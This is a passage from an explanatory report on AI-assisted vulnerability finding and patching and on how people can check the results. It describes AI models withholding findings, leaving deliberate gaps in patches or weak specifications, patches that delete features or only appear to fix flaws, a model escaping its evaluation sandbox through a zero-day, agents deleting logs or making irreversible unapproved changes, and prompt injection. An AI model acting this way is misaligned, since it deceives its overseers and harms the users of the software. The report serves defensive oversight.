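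Brockman argues that the PHP repair was too slow and manual to work as discoveries multiply, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). He is probably right about the volume. The foundation's director told Reuters that PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, with no matching rise in contributors, as The Straits Times reported. But drafting patches faster with AI would not have ended the 2024 stalemate, because the team already had several candidate fixes and couldn't choose between them. The working attack seems to have helped more, because it showed that waiting was dangerous. PHP's security team now plans to let a majority decide.

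People also made mistakes during the release. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the flaws' reference numbers spread online on 20 October, so PHP moved the release forward a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The next morning Chainguard, a company that packages software, published repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could compare these with the old versions to learn what had changed, while most users were still waiting for the patch.

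The October release left a related flaw unfixed, which PHP disclosed two days later. The flaw affected only unusual setups, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) advised users to switch off a feature that tracks file uploads until the next release. That release, on 19 November, fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Several of the new flaws were in other parts of PHP, so their discovery doesn't mean the October patch failed. More people were probably searching the code by then, and at least one security firm, Depthfirst, was using AI to do so.

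### Removing whole classes of flaw

Both PHP2Shell flaws are memory errors; one involves memory that PHP had already released. The PHP engine is written in C, which leaves programmers to avoid such errors themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of them automatically. Rust's compiler (the tool that turns code into a runnable program) rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, unless the programmer marks that code as an exception. Translating a C program into Rust could therefore remove hundreds of flaws that nobody has found yet.

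Rewriting a large program by hand takes years, so people hope AI can do it. DARPA's TRACTOR research programme aims to automate translation from C to Rust. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a recent example of a move to Rust. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, published *Rewriting Bun in Rust* in July 2026. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. But Bun also relies on the C++ JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, and rewriting Bun's own code doesn't remove the flaws in that engine.

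PHP would have a similar problem. Its extensions depend on details of how the engine stores data, so translating PHP into Rust could break them, as the team feared its 2024 fixes would. Translation would also leave some flaws in place. For example, the November release fixed one that let attackers cause PHP to misread where one web request ends and the next begins, and a Rust program can have the same flaw.

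Translation also makes the work harder to supervise. A maintainer can read a ten-line patch, but a translated library may have 100,000 new lines in a language the maintainer barely knows, so a mistake or a planted flaw would be much easier to miss. Translation may be worth that risk for a small library that reads untrusted files, has good tests, and has few programs depending on its internals, but the risk would be much bigger for the PHP engine.

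Formal verification is another option that can leave the existing code in place. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had used the method to check more than 100 open-source libraries and had found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers every possible input, which fuzzing cannot do. But it proves only the property that someone wrote down, so a person still has to decide what the library should guarantee.

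## How can people check the AI's findings and patches?

An AI's security work is easiest to check when it reports a flaw with a working proof of vulnerability, because a reviewer can run the proof and see what happens. A patch is harder to check, because it has to stop every version of the attack without breaking anything else. A severity rating is harder still, because it is partly a judgement about how people use the software. A claim that some code has no flaws is the hardest to check, because the reviewer has nothing to run.

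### A flaw that comes with a proof

Suppose an AI reports that a program writes outside its own memory when it opens a certain file, and the AI attaches that file. A reviewer can open the file in a copy of the program built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal use of memory. If the sanitizer stops the program, the flaw is real, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it found the file.

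The reviewer does need to check that the test is fair. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) accepts a proof only if it enters the program by a route that exists in the real product and shows the harmful effect. It also records three outcomes: the flaw appeared, the flaw didn't appear, or the test didn't run properly. Without the third outcome, a broken test would look like a repaired program, because neither crashes.

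Flaws that don't cause a crash take more judgement to check. If a website lets one customer read another's invoices, the proof has to show one of those invoices, and the reviewer has to know that this customer shouldn't see it.

### Rerunning the proof and the project's tests

The obvious first test of a patch is to run the proof again. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a more careful version, in which an AI confirms that the proof works on the original program, fails after the patch, and works again once the AI removes the patch. The last step helps rule out other reasons the attack failed. All 23 patches in the trial passed, but this shows only that each one blocks a single known attack.

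Maintainers then run regression tests, which they have collected over the years to catch changes that break something. These tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. Its range() function lists the values between two end points, and it crashed when one end point was a number and the other was an empty list. One possible patch adds a check just before the line that crashed and reports an error unless both end points are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately lets programmers mix a number with a numeral in quotation marks, and the patch breaks programs that do so. The maintainers' fix kept this feature and came with a new test for it.

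Le and colleagues collected 112 old flaws whose fixes had come with tests like this one. AI agents could often stop the crash, but their pass rates on the maintainers' new tests were low, and newer models did only slightly better. These tests are useful for grading an AI on old flaws, but they exist because somebody had already worked out the right fix, so a maintainer looking at a new patch usually doesn't have them.

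### How many patches pass and are still wrong

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much rerunning the proof misses. They first looked at an older benchmark and found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the ones developers had already published, so the agents may have been remembering fixes rather than working them out. The agents also tended to add a check where the program crashed, even when the cause was elsewhere.

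PatchBench is meant to prevent both shortcuts. It has 213 tasks from 32 real C and C++ projects. In every task, the cause of the crash lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so a memorised patch would no longer fit. They prepared a correct patch for each task by hand.

They then used fuzzing to produce more inputs that trigger the same flaw, typically a few dozen per task, and ran them against the AI's patch. They also ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of the correctly patched program. Finally, they ran the project's own tests.

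| Agent | Stops the original proof | Also stops related attacks | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped the original proof in 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches (39%) failed a later check. Rerunning the proof also gives nearly the same results for the agents in the first three rows, although the best of them solved 17 percentage points more tasks than the worst.

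In about half of its 81 failures, Codex added a check near the crash but left other routes to the same flaw. Some patches by other agents were cruder. One agent stopped an attack on a memory error in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections, which also removed that feature.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks on which shortcuts fail, so the 39% is not an error rate for ordinary patches. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardened network, so the best agents may now score higher. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, however, increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

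### Comparing the old program with the new one

A maintainer fixing a new flaw has no correct patch to compare the AI's patch with, but does have the old program, which handles most inputs properly. A good patch should change how the program responds to the attack and usually leave its response to harmless inputs unchanged.

*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic check. One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, where a function turned a name into a number and used that number as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. The maintainers added the missing check. A wrong patch also stopped the attack and passed the project's tests, but it reversed a condition and so rejected every valid name. Running the original and wrongly patched programs on any valid name exposes the mistake, because the original creates a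 file and the patched one rejects the name.

Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 118 memory flaws from 40 projects. They used 134 correct patches and 251 wrong ones, which they made by altering correct patches, for example by reversing a condition or moving a limit by one. Every wrong patch still stopped the original attack. A language model suggested harmless inputs that might make the patched program behave differently from the original. Running those inputs and watching for build failures or new crashes caught 6% of the wrong patches, while comparing the two programs' behaviour caught 64%. The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches, often because the maintainers had changed the behaviour on purpose.

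Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common wrong patches are. Suppose 100 patches in 1,000 are wrong. At these rates, the comparison would flag 64 wrong patches and 162 correct ones, so about 28% of its warnings would be justified. Of the 774 patches it passed, 36 (4.7%) would still be wrong, roughly half the original error rate of 10%. Reviewers would have 226 patches to read closely instead of 1,000. The real benefit may be smaller, since an AI's mistakes may be harder to expose than a reversed condition.

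Deciding whether a difference between an AI's fix and the correct one matters can also be hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI fixes for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's basic tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing each fix with the correct one raised suspicions about 260, of which 215 had passed the developers' tests. People examined 77 of the suspicious fixes by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

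### Attacking the patch

Plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use in their builds, shows why someone should attack a patch as well as test it. The library unpacks archives into a folder. An archive could contain a file called "../escape.txt", which would land outside the folder because the two dots mean "the folder above". The maintainers fixed this in 2016 by checking that the file's full path began with the folder's path.

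But their check only tested whether the file's path began with the same characters as the folder's path. If the folder was called "target", a file in a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" passed. Rerunning the original attack would not have found this gap, which the maintainers closed in 2025, more than nine years later.

P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, looks for such gaps automatically. One agent, the attacker, uses a description of the flaw to write a proof of vulnerability, which is an attack that exploits the flaw. Another agent, the patcher, writes a patch that blocks the attack. The attacker then tries to break the patched program, and each new attack that works joins the list the patch has to block. This repeats for up to four rounds. Ordinary software runs the attacks and decides which ones worked, so neither agent judges its own work. The software also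 reverses any change the attacker makes to the program or the patcher makes to the attacks, which prevents the attacker from succeeding by weakening the program and the patcher from succeeding by deleting attacks.

The researchers tried P2Patch on 101 known flaws with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker beat a patch that had already blocked the original proof. The software didn't check how different the attacks were, so some may have been the same attack in a slightly different form. With three other models, the attacker succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs.

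The extra rounds also improved the patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested them against attacks they had written in advance and never shown to the agents. Among the attacks that the official fix blocked, P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7% on average, compared with 78.1% for patches written in one pass. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which still seems cheap for a widely used library.

A failed attack doesn't show that a patch is complete. In four runs, the attacker was still breaking patches in the last round, so it might have found more gaps with more rounds. In each run, the same model wrote the patches and attacked them. If it left a gap on purpose, it could choose not to attack there, so a reviewer who suspects a model should use a different one to attack its patches.

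### Expert review

An expert can work out what caused a flaw and judge whether the patch removes the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this review as usually reliable but labour-intensive.

Reviewers catch many bad patches that automatic checks accept. In *SoK* (2026), a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, two experts read patches that had passed every automatic test. They rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Both agents used a model from early 2025, so current agents probably do better. Reviewing patches may remain more expensive than generating them even as agents improve. The model cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for the simpler agent, while the experts spent a person-week reviewing each agent's patches.

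Many of the mistakes would be hard to catch without understanding the program. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the error that caused it. One patch made an image library produce slightly wrong colours at the edges. Another dealt with network equipment and required knowledge of an industry standard to get right.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, got similar results when he asked an AI for problems in the kernel and received 60, each with a fix. He judged about a third of the fixes wrong, though even those pointed to a fairly real problem, according to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* quotes him as saying that at least a third of AI results on kernel security issues are "flat out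 wrong or harmful". These fractions are one expert's rough estimates, but he reviews such patches as part of his job.

Experts also miss things. People wrote the 2016 fix for plexus-utils, and a gap in it remained in public code for nine years. Expert review works best after the automatic checks have removed the obvious failures, so the expert can focus on what the program is supposed to do.

### Severity ratings

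People can check a severity rating by comparing it with ratings from other sources, since they can't test it by running it. Anthropic (2026) does this on a public dashboard for the flaws Claude finds in open-source software. The dashboard lists Claude's first rating separately from those of an outside security firm and the project's maintainers. If the firm later revises its rating, the dashboard shows both values. Comparing ratings across hundreds of flaws could show whether Claude consistently rates them too high. The comparison is incomplete, though, because maintainers' ratings are available only when they provide them, usually in a published advisory.

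A working exploit can settle part of a disagreement about how serious a flaw is. If it takes over a server, the flaw is at least that serious. A failed attempt to write an exploit doesn't show that the flaw is less serious, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet, as with PHP in 2024. A rating that is too low is therefore harder to correct than one that is too high. It is also more dangerous, since people may not look at the flaw again for years. Reviewers who can check only some ratings should include a random sample of the low ones.

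### Why it is harder to check that something is absent

One example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but showing that none exists means establishing that no possible input triggers one. A file of only 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ different forms, too many to try. A reviewer who doubts a report that found no flaws can repeat the search, but if the second search also finds nothing, the same doubt remains.

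Checking for omissions matters more if the AI might have a reason to leave out a flaw, because an unreported flaw doesn't cause anything to fail until an attacker discovers it.

Reviewers can at least check how the AI searched. Logs show which files it opened and which tests it ran, and a coverage tool shows which lines of code those tests reached. If an AI declares 400 files clean but opened only 90, reviewers can see that in the logs. The logs can't show whether the AI understood what it read, or whether it noticed a flaw and didn't mention it.

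### Testing with seeded flaws

To estimate how much an AI leaves out, people can add flaws to a private copy of the code, ask the AI to search it, and count how many of those flaws it reports.

Suppose the AI can find every seed but withholds a share w of its findings, chosen at random. It reports any one seed with probability 1 − w, so with k seeds:

chance that it reports every seed = (1 − w)^k

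An AI that withholds 10% of its findings has about a 0.5% chance of reporting all 50 seeds, so the test would almost certainly catch it. An AI that withholds 1% would pass about 61% of the time, and one that withholds 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching the AI, a tester needs about 3/w seeds, where w is the fraction withheld. That is 300 seeds if the AI withholds 1% and 3,000 if it withholds 0.1%. Seeding therefore works well against frequent omissions but could easily miss an AI that withholds a single important flaw among a thousand findings.

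An AI that misses a planted flaw isn't necessarily hiding it, because the AI may not have been good enough to find the flaw. In DARPA's competition, every finalist missed two planted flaws that only data scrambled in several steps could trigger, and limited skill is enough to explain those misses.

The calculation fails if the AI can recognise the seeds, because it could report all of them, withhold real flaws, and still get a perfect score. Some seeds are easy to recognise. According to *SoK*, a few of the flaws in DARPA's competition were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", and an agent could fix them by deleting them. Real flaws from a project's past look more natural, but a model may remember them from its training. Moving them into newer code and rewriting the code around them, as Shen and colleagues did, should make that less likely.

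Seeding is especially difficult with open-source code because the original is public. An AI that has memorized the original, or can download it, could compare it with the test copy and see what the tester added. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Private code that the AI has never seen makes a better test.

### Searching twice

Another method, which doesn't require planting flaws, is to have two searchers examine the same code separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

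Say the first searcher finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's flaws. If the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws, so its 50 findings suggest a total of 100. In general:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each searcher found, and m is the number both found. Together the two searchers found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), so they missed an estimated 20.

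Now suppose the two searchers are related models with similar training, and they share 45 flaws instead of 30. The formula then estimates a total of about 67. Together they found 65, so they seem to have missed only about two. But if the code contains 100 flaws, they missed 35. They overlap so much because they have the same strengths and blind spots, but the formula gives a lower total whenever the overlap is larger, whatever the reason.

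Two copies of one model would be the worst choice, because both may leave out the same flaws on purpose. Even unrelated searchers find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, since some flaws are easy for anyone to find. The estimate of remaining flaws is therefore usually too low, and a reviewer should read it as "at least about 20 more". A fuzzer and a language model make a better pair than two language models because they search in different ways. That pair is still far from perfect, since the fuzzer may miss a flaw that causes no crash.

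### Anthropic's ledger of findings

Outsiders also can't see what an AI company knows about flaws it hasn't published, and the company can't publish the details without helping attackers. Anthropic's dashboard partly solves this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

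For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic writes a document that includes the project, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. At first, it publishes only the document's hash and the date. After sending the report to the maintainers, it adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date to the ledger. When the period for private repair ends, it reveals the project and normally publishes the document too. Anyone can then check that the document's hash matches the one published earlier.

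A match proves that the document existed, word for word, when Anthropic published the hash. If the ledger shows a hash from March and the maintainers first heard about the flaw in July, Anthropic can't claim that it learned of the flaw in June. It also can't rewrite its first assessment unnoticed. The published date comes from Anthropic, so the strongest evidence is a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time. The hash also shows only that Anthropic knew about the flaw by that date. The document gives an earlier discovery time, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for it.

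Entries stay in the ledger even when Anthropic withdraws them. In November 2026, some of its published totals fell because it had found that many of its reports duplicated one another. It marked the duplicates in the ledger instead of deleting them. However, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders can tell that it was withdrawn but not what it was, because they see only the hash and the date Anthropic committed to it.

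The ledger may not include every flaw Claude finds. Anthropic counts every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces as a "candidate", but it doesn't promise to enter every candidate in the ledger. Even if it did, Claude would first have to report the flaw. A ledger is therefore a good check on a company that delays or rewrites its findings, but a weak check on an AI that withholds them. It would be stronger if the fuzzer or sanitizer recorded each crash directly, before the AI could decide whether to report it. The ledger would still miss any flaw the AI noticed only by reading the code.

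### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification is the only method that can directly confirm that a program lacks a particular flaw. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the code meets the specification for every possible input.

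A machine-checked proof is particularly useful with an AI that people don't fully trust. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, because a sound checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to trust the checker, but they can keep it small and examine it carefully. They should also read the list of assumptions the proof relies on.

Until recently, people mostly reserved formal verification for small, critical programs, because writing the proofs took so much expert labour. AI changes this because a model can try thousands of versions of a proof, and the checker rejects the bad ones without anyone having to read them. There is no comparably easy and reliable way to check patches.

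But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Suppose someone had specified that plexus-utils must only write files whose paths begin with the path of the chosen folder. The faulty 2016 code meets that specification, so a checker would have accepted the proof, and the attack through "target_EVIL" would still have worked. If the AI writes both the specification and the proof, it could make this mistake or choose a weak specification on purpose, and the checker wouldn't detect either.

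A person who reads a short specification carefully may catch this. That is much harder for a language like PHP, where nobody has written down everything it should do and a detail such as a numeral in quotation marks can affect thousands of websites.

A proof can also fail because it leaves out part of the real system. A proof that treats a file path as plain text doesn't cover shortcuts, which are files that redirect the computer to another folder. An archive could create a shortcut inside the target folder and then write through it, so the file would land outside the folder even though its path begins correctly. Most proofs also assume that the hardware works as designed, so they don't cover hardware attacks such as Rowhammer. Nor can a proof about a program's code prevent an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

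Supporters of formal verification argue that capable AI will eventually find the flaws in anything people build without proofs. They expect AI to do most of the proving, so ordinary programmers will only have to ask for proofs. Doubters agree that AI will write the proofs, but think the main obstacle is that people would have to change how they develop software and replace a great deal of existing infrastructure, some of it physical. They estimate this would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with help from powerful AI.

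The doubters are more convincing about whole hospitals or power grids, where equipment can stay in use for decades, but the supporters have a better case for individual libraries. Anthropic's work on more than 100 libraries suggests this has already begun. A library that reads untrusted files is a good place to start. A maintainer can understand a specification as short as "never reads or writes outside its own memory," and proving it would rule out both errors behind PHP2Shell.

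## What access do these jobs require?

A maintainer can reject a bad patch only if the AI cannot release it first. Whether it can depends on its access, and defensive jobs require very different amounts of access. An AI can search a public software library for vulnerabilities with the same access as any stranger, but to replace a stolen password on a live server, it needs permissions that an intruder would want.

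### Seven levels of access

| What the AI can do | Tasks this makes possible | Worst result of misuse or error |
|---|---|---|
| Read public code | Search open-source projects for possible flaws | The AI misses or hides a serious flaw, and people stop looking for it |
| Run code in isolation | Confirm flaws and test patches | The AI builds a working exploit or breaks out of the sandbox |
| Read private code and logs | Review a company's own software and triage alerts | Passwords and customer data leak, or the AI dismisses a real break-in |
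| Hold undisclosed vulnerabilities | Sort reports, contact maintainers and prepare fixes | Attackers get the details and use them before a patch exists |
| Propose changes | Draft patches for people to review | A planted flaw gets past the reviewer |
| Merge and release changes | Deliver fixes without waiting for a person | A harmful update reaches everyone who installs it |
| Change production systems, identities and keys | Install patches, close accounts and cut off an intruder | The AI shuts down a hospital's computers, lets an attacker in or helps steal model weights |

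Production systems are the live systems that customers and staff depend on. Identities are the accounts of people and programs, and keys are secret codes that prove an account or a software release is genuine.

A company grants most of these levels of access deliberately, for example by creating an account. But an AI that reads public code and runs it in isolation has the details of an undisclosed vulnerability as soon as it finds one, whether or not anyone meant to trust it with them.

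Isolation can also fail if the AI finds a flaw in the sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, reports that in OpenAI's evaluation before the attack on Hugging Face, the models reached the internet partly by exploiting a zero-day in third-party software that OpenAI was running. A sandbox for a security AI should therefore be on a network with nothing valuable nearby.

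A company can also give people an AI's findings without giving them the AI. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes how Anthropic began doing this with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. Business customers choose a code repository for the model to scan and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes. People who use the model through a partner's security product can't ask it to write an exploit. This limits misuse by customers, but the model still reads the code and determines what gets reported.

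Governments have been cautious about the higher levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out releasing software, changing production systems and most work with private logs. Yet in July, after the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding, which is more practical because most security work involves sensitive information.

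### Why knowledge is a form of access

A list of unpatched flaws is dangerous even if the AI that holds it has no other permissions. Suppose an AI can read a company's code and write a report, but can't log in to anything. If the report describes a way around the login page, anyone who gets the report can use it to break in.

Even a list of minor flaws needs protection. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to chain several less severe flaws into a serious attack.

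Brockman suggests giving an agent the company's whole backlog of security findings, including scanner results, old tickets and reports from outside researchers, so it can work out which flaws an attacker could exploit and which to fix first. This saves defenders a lot of work, but an attacker who stole the results would be spared the same work. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online after the October PHP patches, and defenders had to check each one. An attacker with a stolen list of confirmed flaws and working proofs wouldn't need to do that checking.

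Patches also reveal the flaws they fix. Help Net Security reported that Google's researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server. The system compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it without a person's help. An AI that posts a draft patch in a public repository could therefore reveal the flaw to attackers, even if its message never mentions security.

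The details can also leak by accident. An agent that keeps notes between jobs might reveal a flaw in one customer's code while working for another. It might also paste a suspicious function into an outside search tool, giving its operator a copy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that tools may run outside the system that monitors the agent, so a faulty tool could leak data unnoticed, and a compromised agent could use such a tool to smuggle data out.

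Defenders can reduce these leaks by using a fresh copy of the AI for each project, clearing its memory afterwards and cutting it off from outside tools. They can also store the working proof of a flaw separately from its description and let only the people repairing the flaw open the proof. However, an agent whose memory is cleared can't recognise a mistake it saw in an earlier project, and an agent without a search tool can't look up how a library is supposed to behave.

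The size of the list also depends on how fast people repair the flaws. If the search and the repairs go at a steady pace, then on average:

flaws held = flaws found per week × weeks each takes to fix

An AI that finds 20 flaws a week, each of which takes 12 weeks to fix, holds a list of 240 unfixed flaws. Halving the repair time would halve the list without any change to the AI. If maintainers can fix only 15 flaws a week, the list grows by five every week. More searching then mostly adds to what thieves could steal, unless it helps maintainers better choose which flaws to fix first or attackers are about to find the same flaws.

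### Ordinary precautions for an AI worker

Companies already limit what a single employee can do, and the joint guidance applies many of the same precautions to AI agents. Each precaution makes the agent slower or less useful.

Least privilege limits which files an agent can open, what it can do and for how long. Kovalsky reports in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that in August 2025 attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens gave access to more than any one task required, so the attackers didn't have to trick the AI. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but his explanation of how agents end up with too much access is plausible. Developers keep connecting an agent to new tools, broad access is quicker to set up, and nobody goes back to reduce it.

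Narrow access takes time to design. The agent also has to stop whenever it needs a file nobody thought to include. If it can see just one system, it may miss flaws that appear only when that system interacts with another.

Short-lived credentials are passwords or tokens that expire when the job ends, so a thief has less time to use them. But according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after first infecting a machine. At that pace, an attacker who stole a one-hour token as soon as the agent received it could still use it for 52 minutes. Shorter lifetimes would help, but they interrupt long jobs, and the agent can't work at all if the system that issues the tokens fails. Checking permission at each action also helps, because it lets the company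 stop the agent in the middle of a job.

Separation of duties means that no worker can complete a dangerous task alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest assigning planning, reading and acting to separate agents. They also recommend having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. In a bank, this works because two clerks would have to conspire to steal. Two copies of one AI could fail together without conspiring, so a different model should take the second role. The company then has to test and maintain both models, and passing work between agents takes time and can lose details.

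Requiring a person's approval is usually the strongest of these precautions, but also the slowest. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Some attackers who use AI start stealing data within minutes of first breaking in.

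Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an AI asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes three minutes to consider properly. That is ten hours of work, so one person would have to rush some of them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse. The people who run the system should choose those actions in advance, because an AI left to choose could decide that a harmful action doesn't need approval.

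An AI can sometimes make changes that it can't reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an assistant that made unapproved changes to an Australian gym's booking system, including removing another customer from a waiting list, and couldn't put the customer back.

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, called for organisations to authorise containment in advance so that they can contain intrusions faster, according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. MeriTalk reported that the agency wants organisations to name the people who can order containment. A company could apply the same idea to an AI by, for example, letting it disconnect one laptop for 30 minutes but requiring a person's approval to disconnect a server or a second laptop. A mistake would then interrupt one employee's work for half an hour. The limit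 would also slow the response to an intruder who had taken over 50 laptops, so the company would need someone on call to approve further disconnections.

Roth wants organisations to reduce the need for fast decisions by removing services, features and long-lived credentials they can't justify. An AI with read-only access could help by listing candidates for removal. The drawback is that somebody may lose a feature they used.

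Finally, the AI shouldn't be able to alter the logs of its own work. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs updates and can write to almost every file on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, deleting records that could have shown a break-in. According to MeriTalk, CISA advises sending logs to a separate, tamper-protected system, where neither the agent nor an intruder using its account could easily delete them. This hardly slows the agent down, but storing and reading the logs is expensive because agents produce a lot of repetitive text. The company also has to guard the logs, since they may contain passwords or details of unpatched flaws.

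There should also be a plan for when these precautions fail. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting.

### Hijacking through what the AI reads

Security agents have to read material that attackers wrote, because their job is to examine suspicious material. An attacker can leave instructions for the agent in a code comment, a bug report or a username typed at a login page, which the server may copy into its logs.

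A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website runs it by mistake. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

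He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. Even an aligned agent can mistake an attacker's message for one from its principals.

Training can make the mistake less likely, and so can clearly marking which text comes from outside. But attackers can keep trying. If one hostile message in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking known phrases helps little because attackers can reword them. Failed attempts can still help defenders, since an agent that suddenly requests tools it isn't allowed to use may be under attack.

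A more reliable approach is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something, its permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. An agent reading a stranger's library could then do only what the company would let the stranger do, and an agent reading an intruder's messages could do almost nothing. Such restrictions would clearly make agents less useful. David C mentioned a proposal whose author, The Record reported, accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

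Separating roles can recover some of that usefulness. One agent reads the logs but can only answer a fixed question, such as whether laptop 14 shows signs of a break-in. Ordinary software receives the yes or no and decides whether the rules allow it to disconnect the laptop. An attacker who hijacks the reader can make it give the wrong answer, which might hide a real break-in, but can't make it create a new administrator account. The company loses an agent's ability to respond to something nobody planned for. If even a wrong yes or no could do unacceptable damage, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

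Attackers can also take over an agent without manipulating the model. Google's November 2026 report describes a group, suspected of links to North Korea, that attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group posed as recruiters, got employees to run harmful scripts, and then reached the organisations' internal code. According to Help Net Security, the attackers changed the configuration files of Anthropic's Claude Code so that launching it downloaded a backdoor. They also named the access tokens they created after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to blend in.

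Better alignment would probably not have prevented this, because the harmful instruction was in the tool's settings and took effect when the tool started. According to Hindustan Times, Google described the start-up features of AI agents as a way for attackers to get into companies. The case also shows that permission to change code can be more powerful than it looks, since anyone who can edit a repository's settings files may be able to run commands on the computer of every developer who opens it. Companies should review changes to those files as carefully as changes to the software they release. They can also keep a register of their agents' accounts, as the joint guidance recommends, so that an unknown token named after an AI assistant looks suspicious.

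### One library, two jobs

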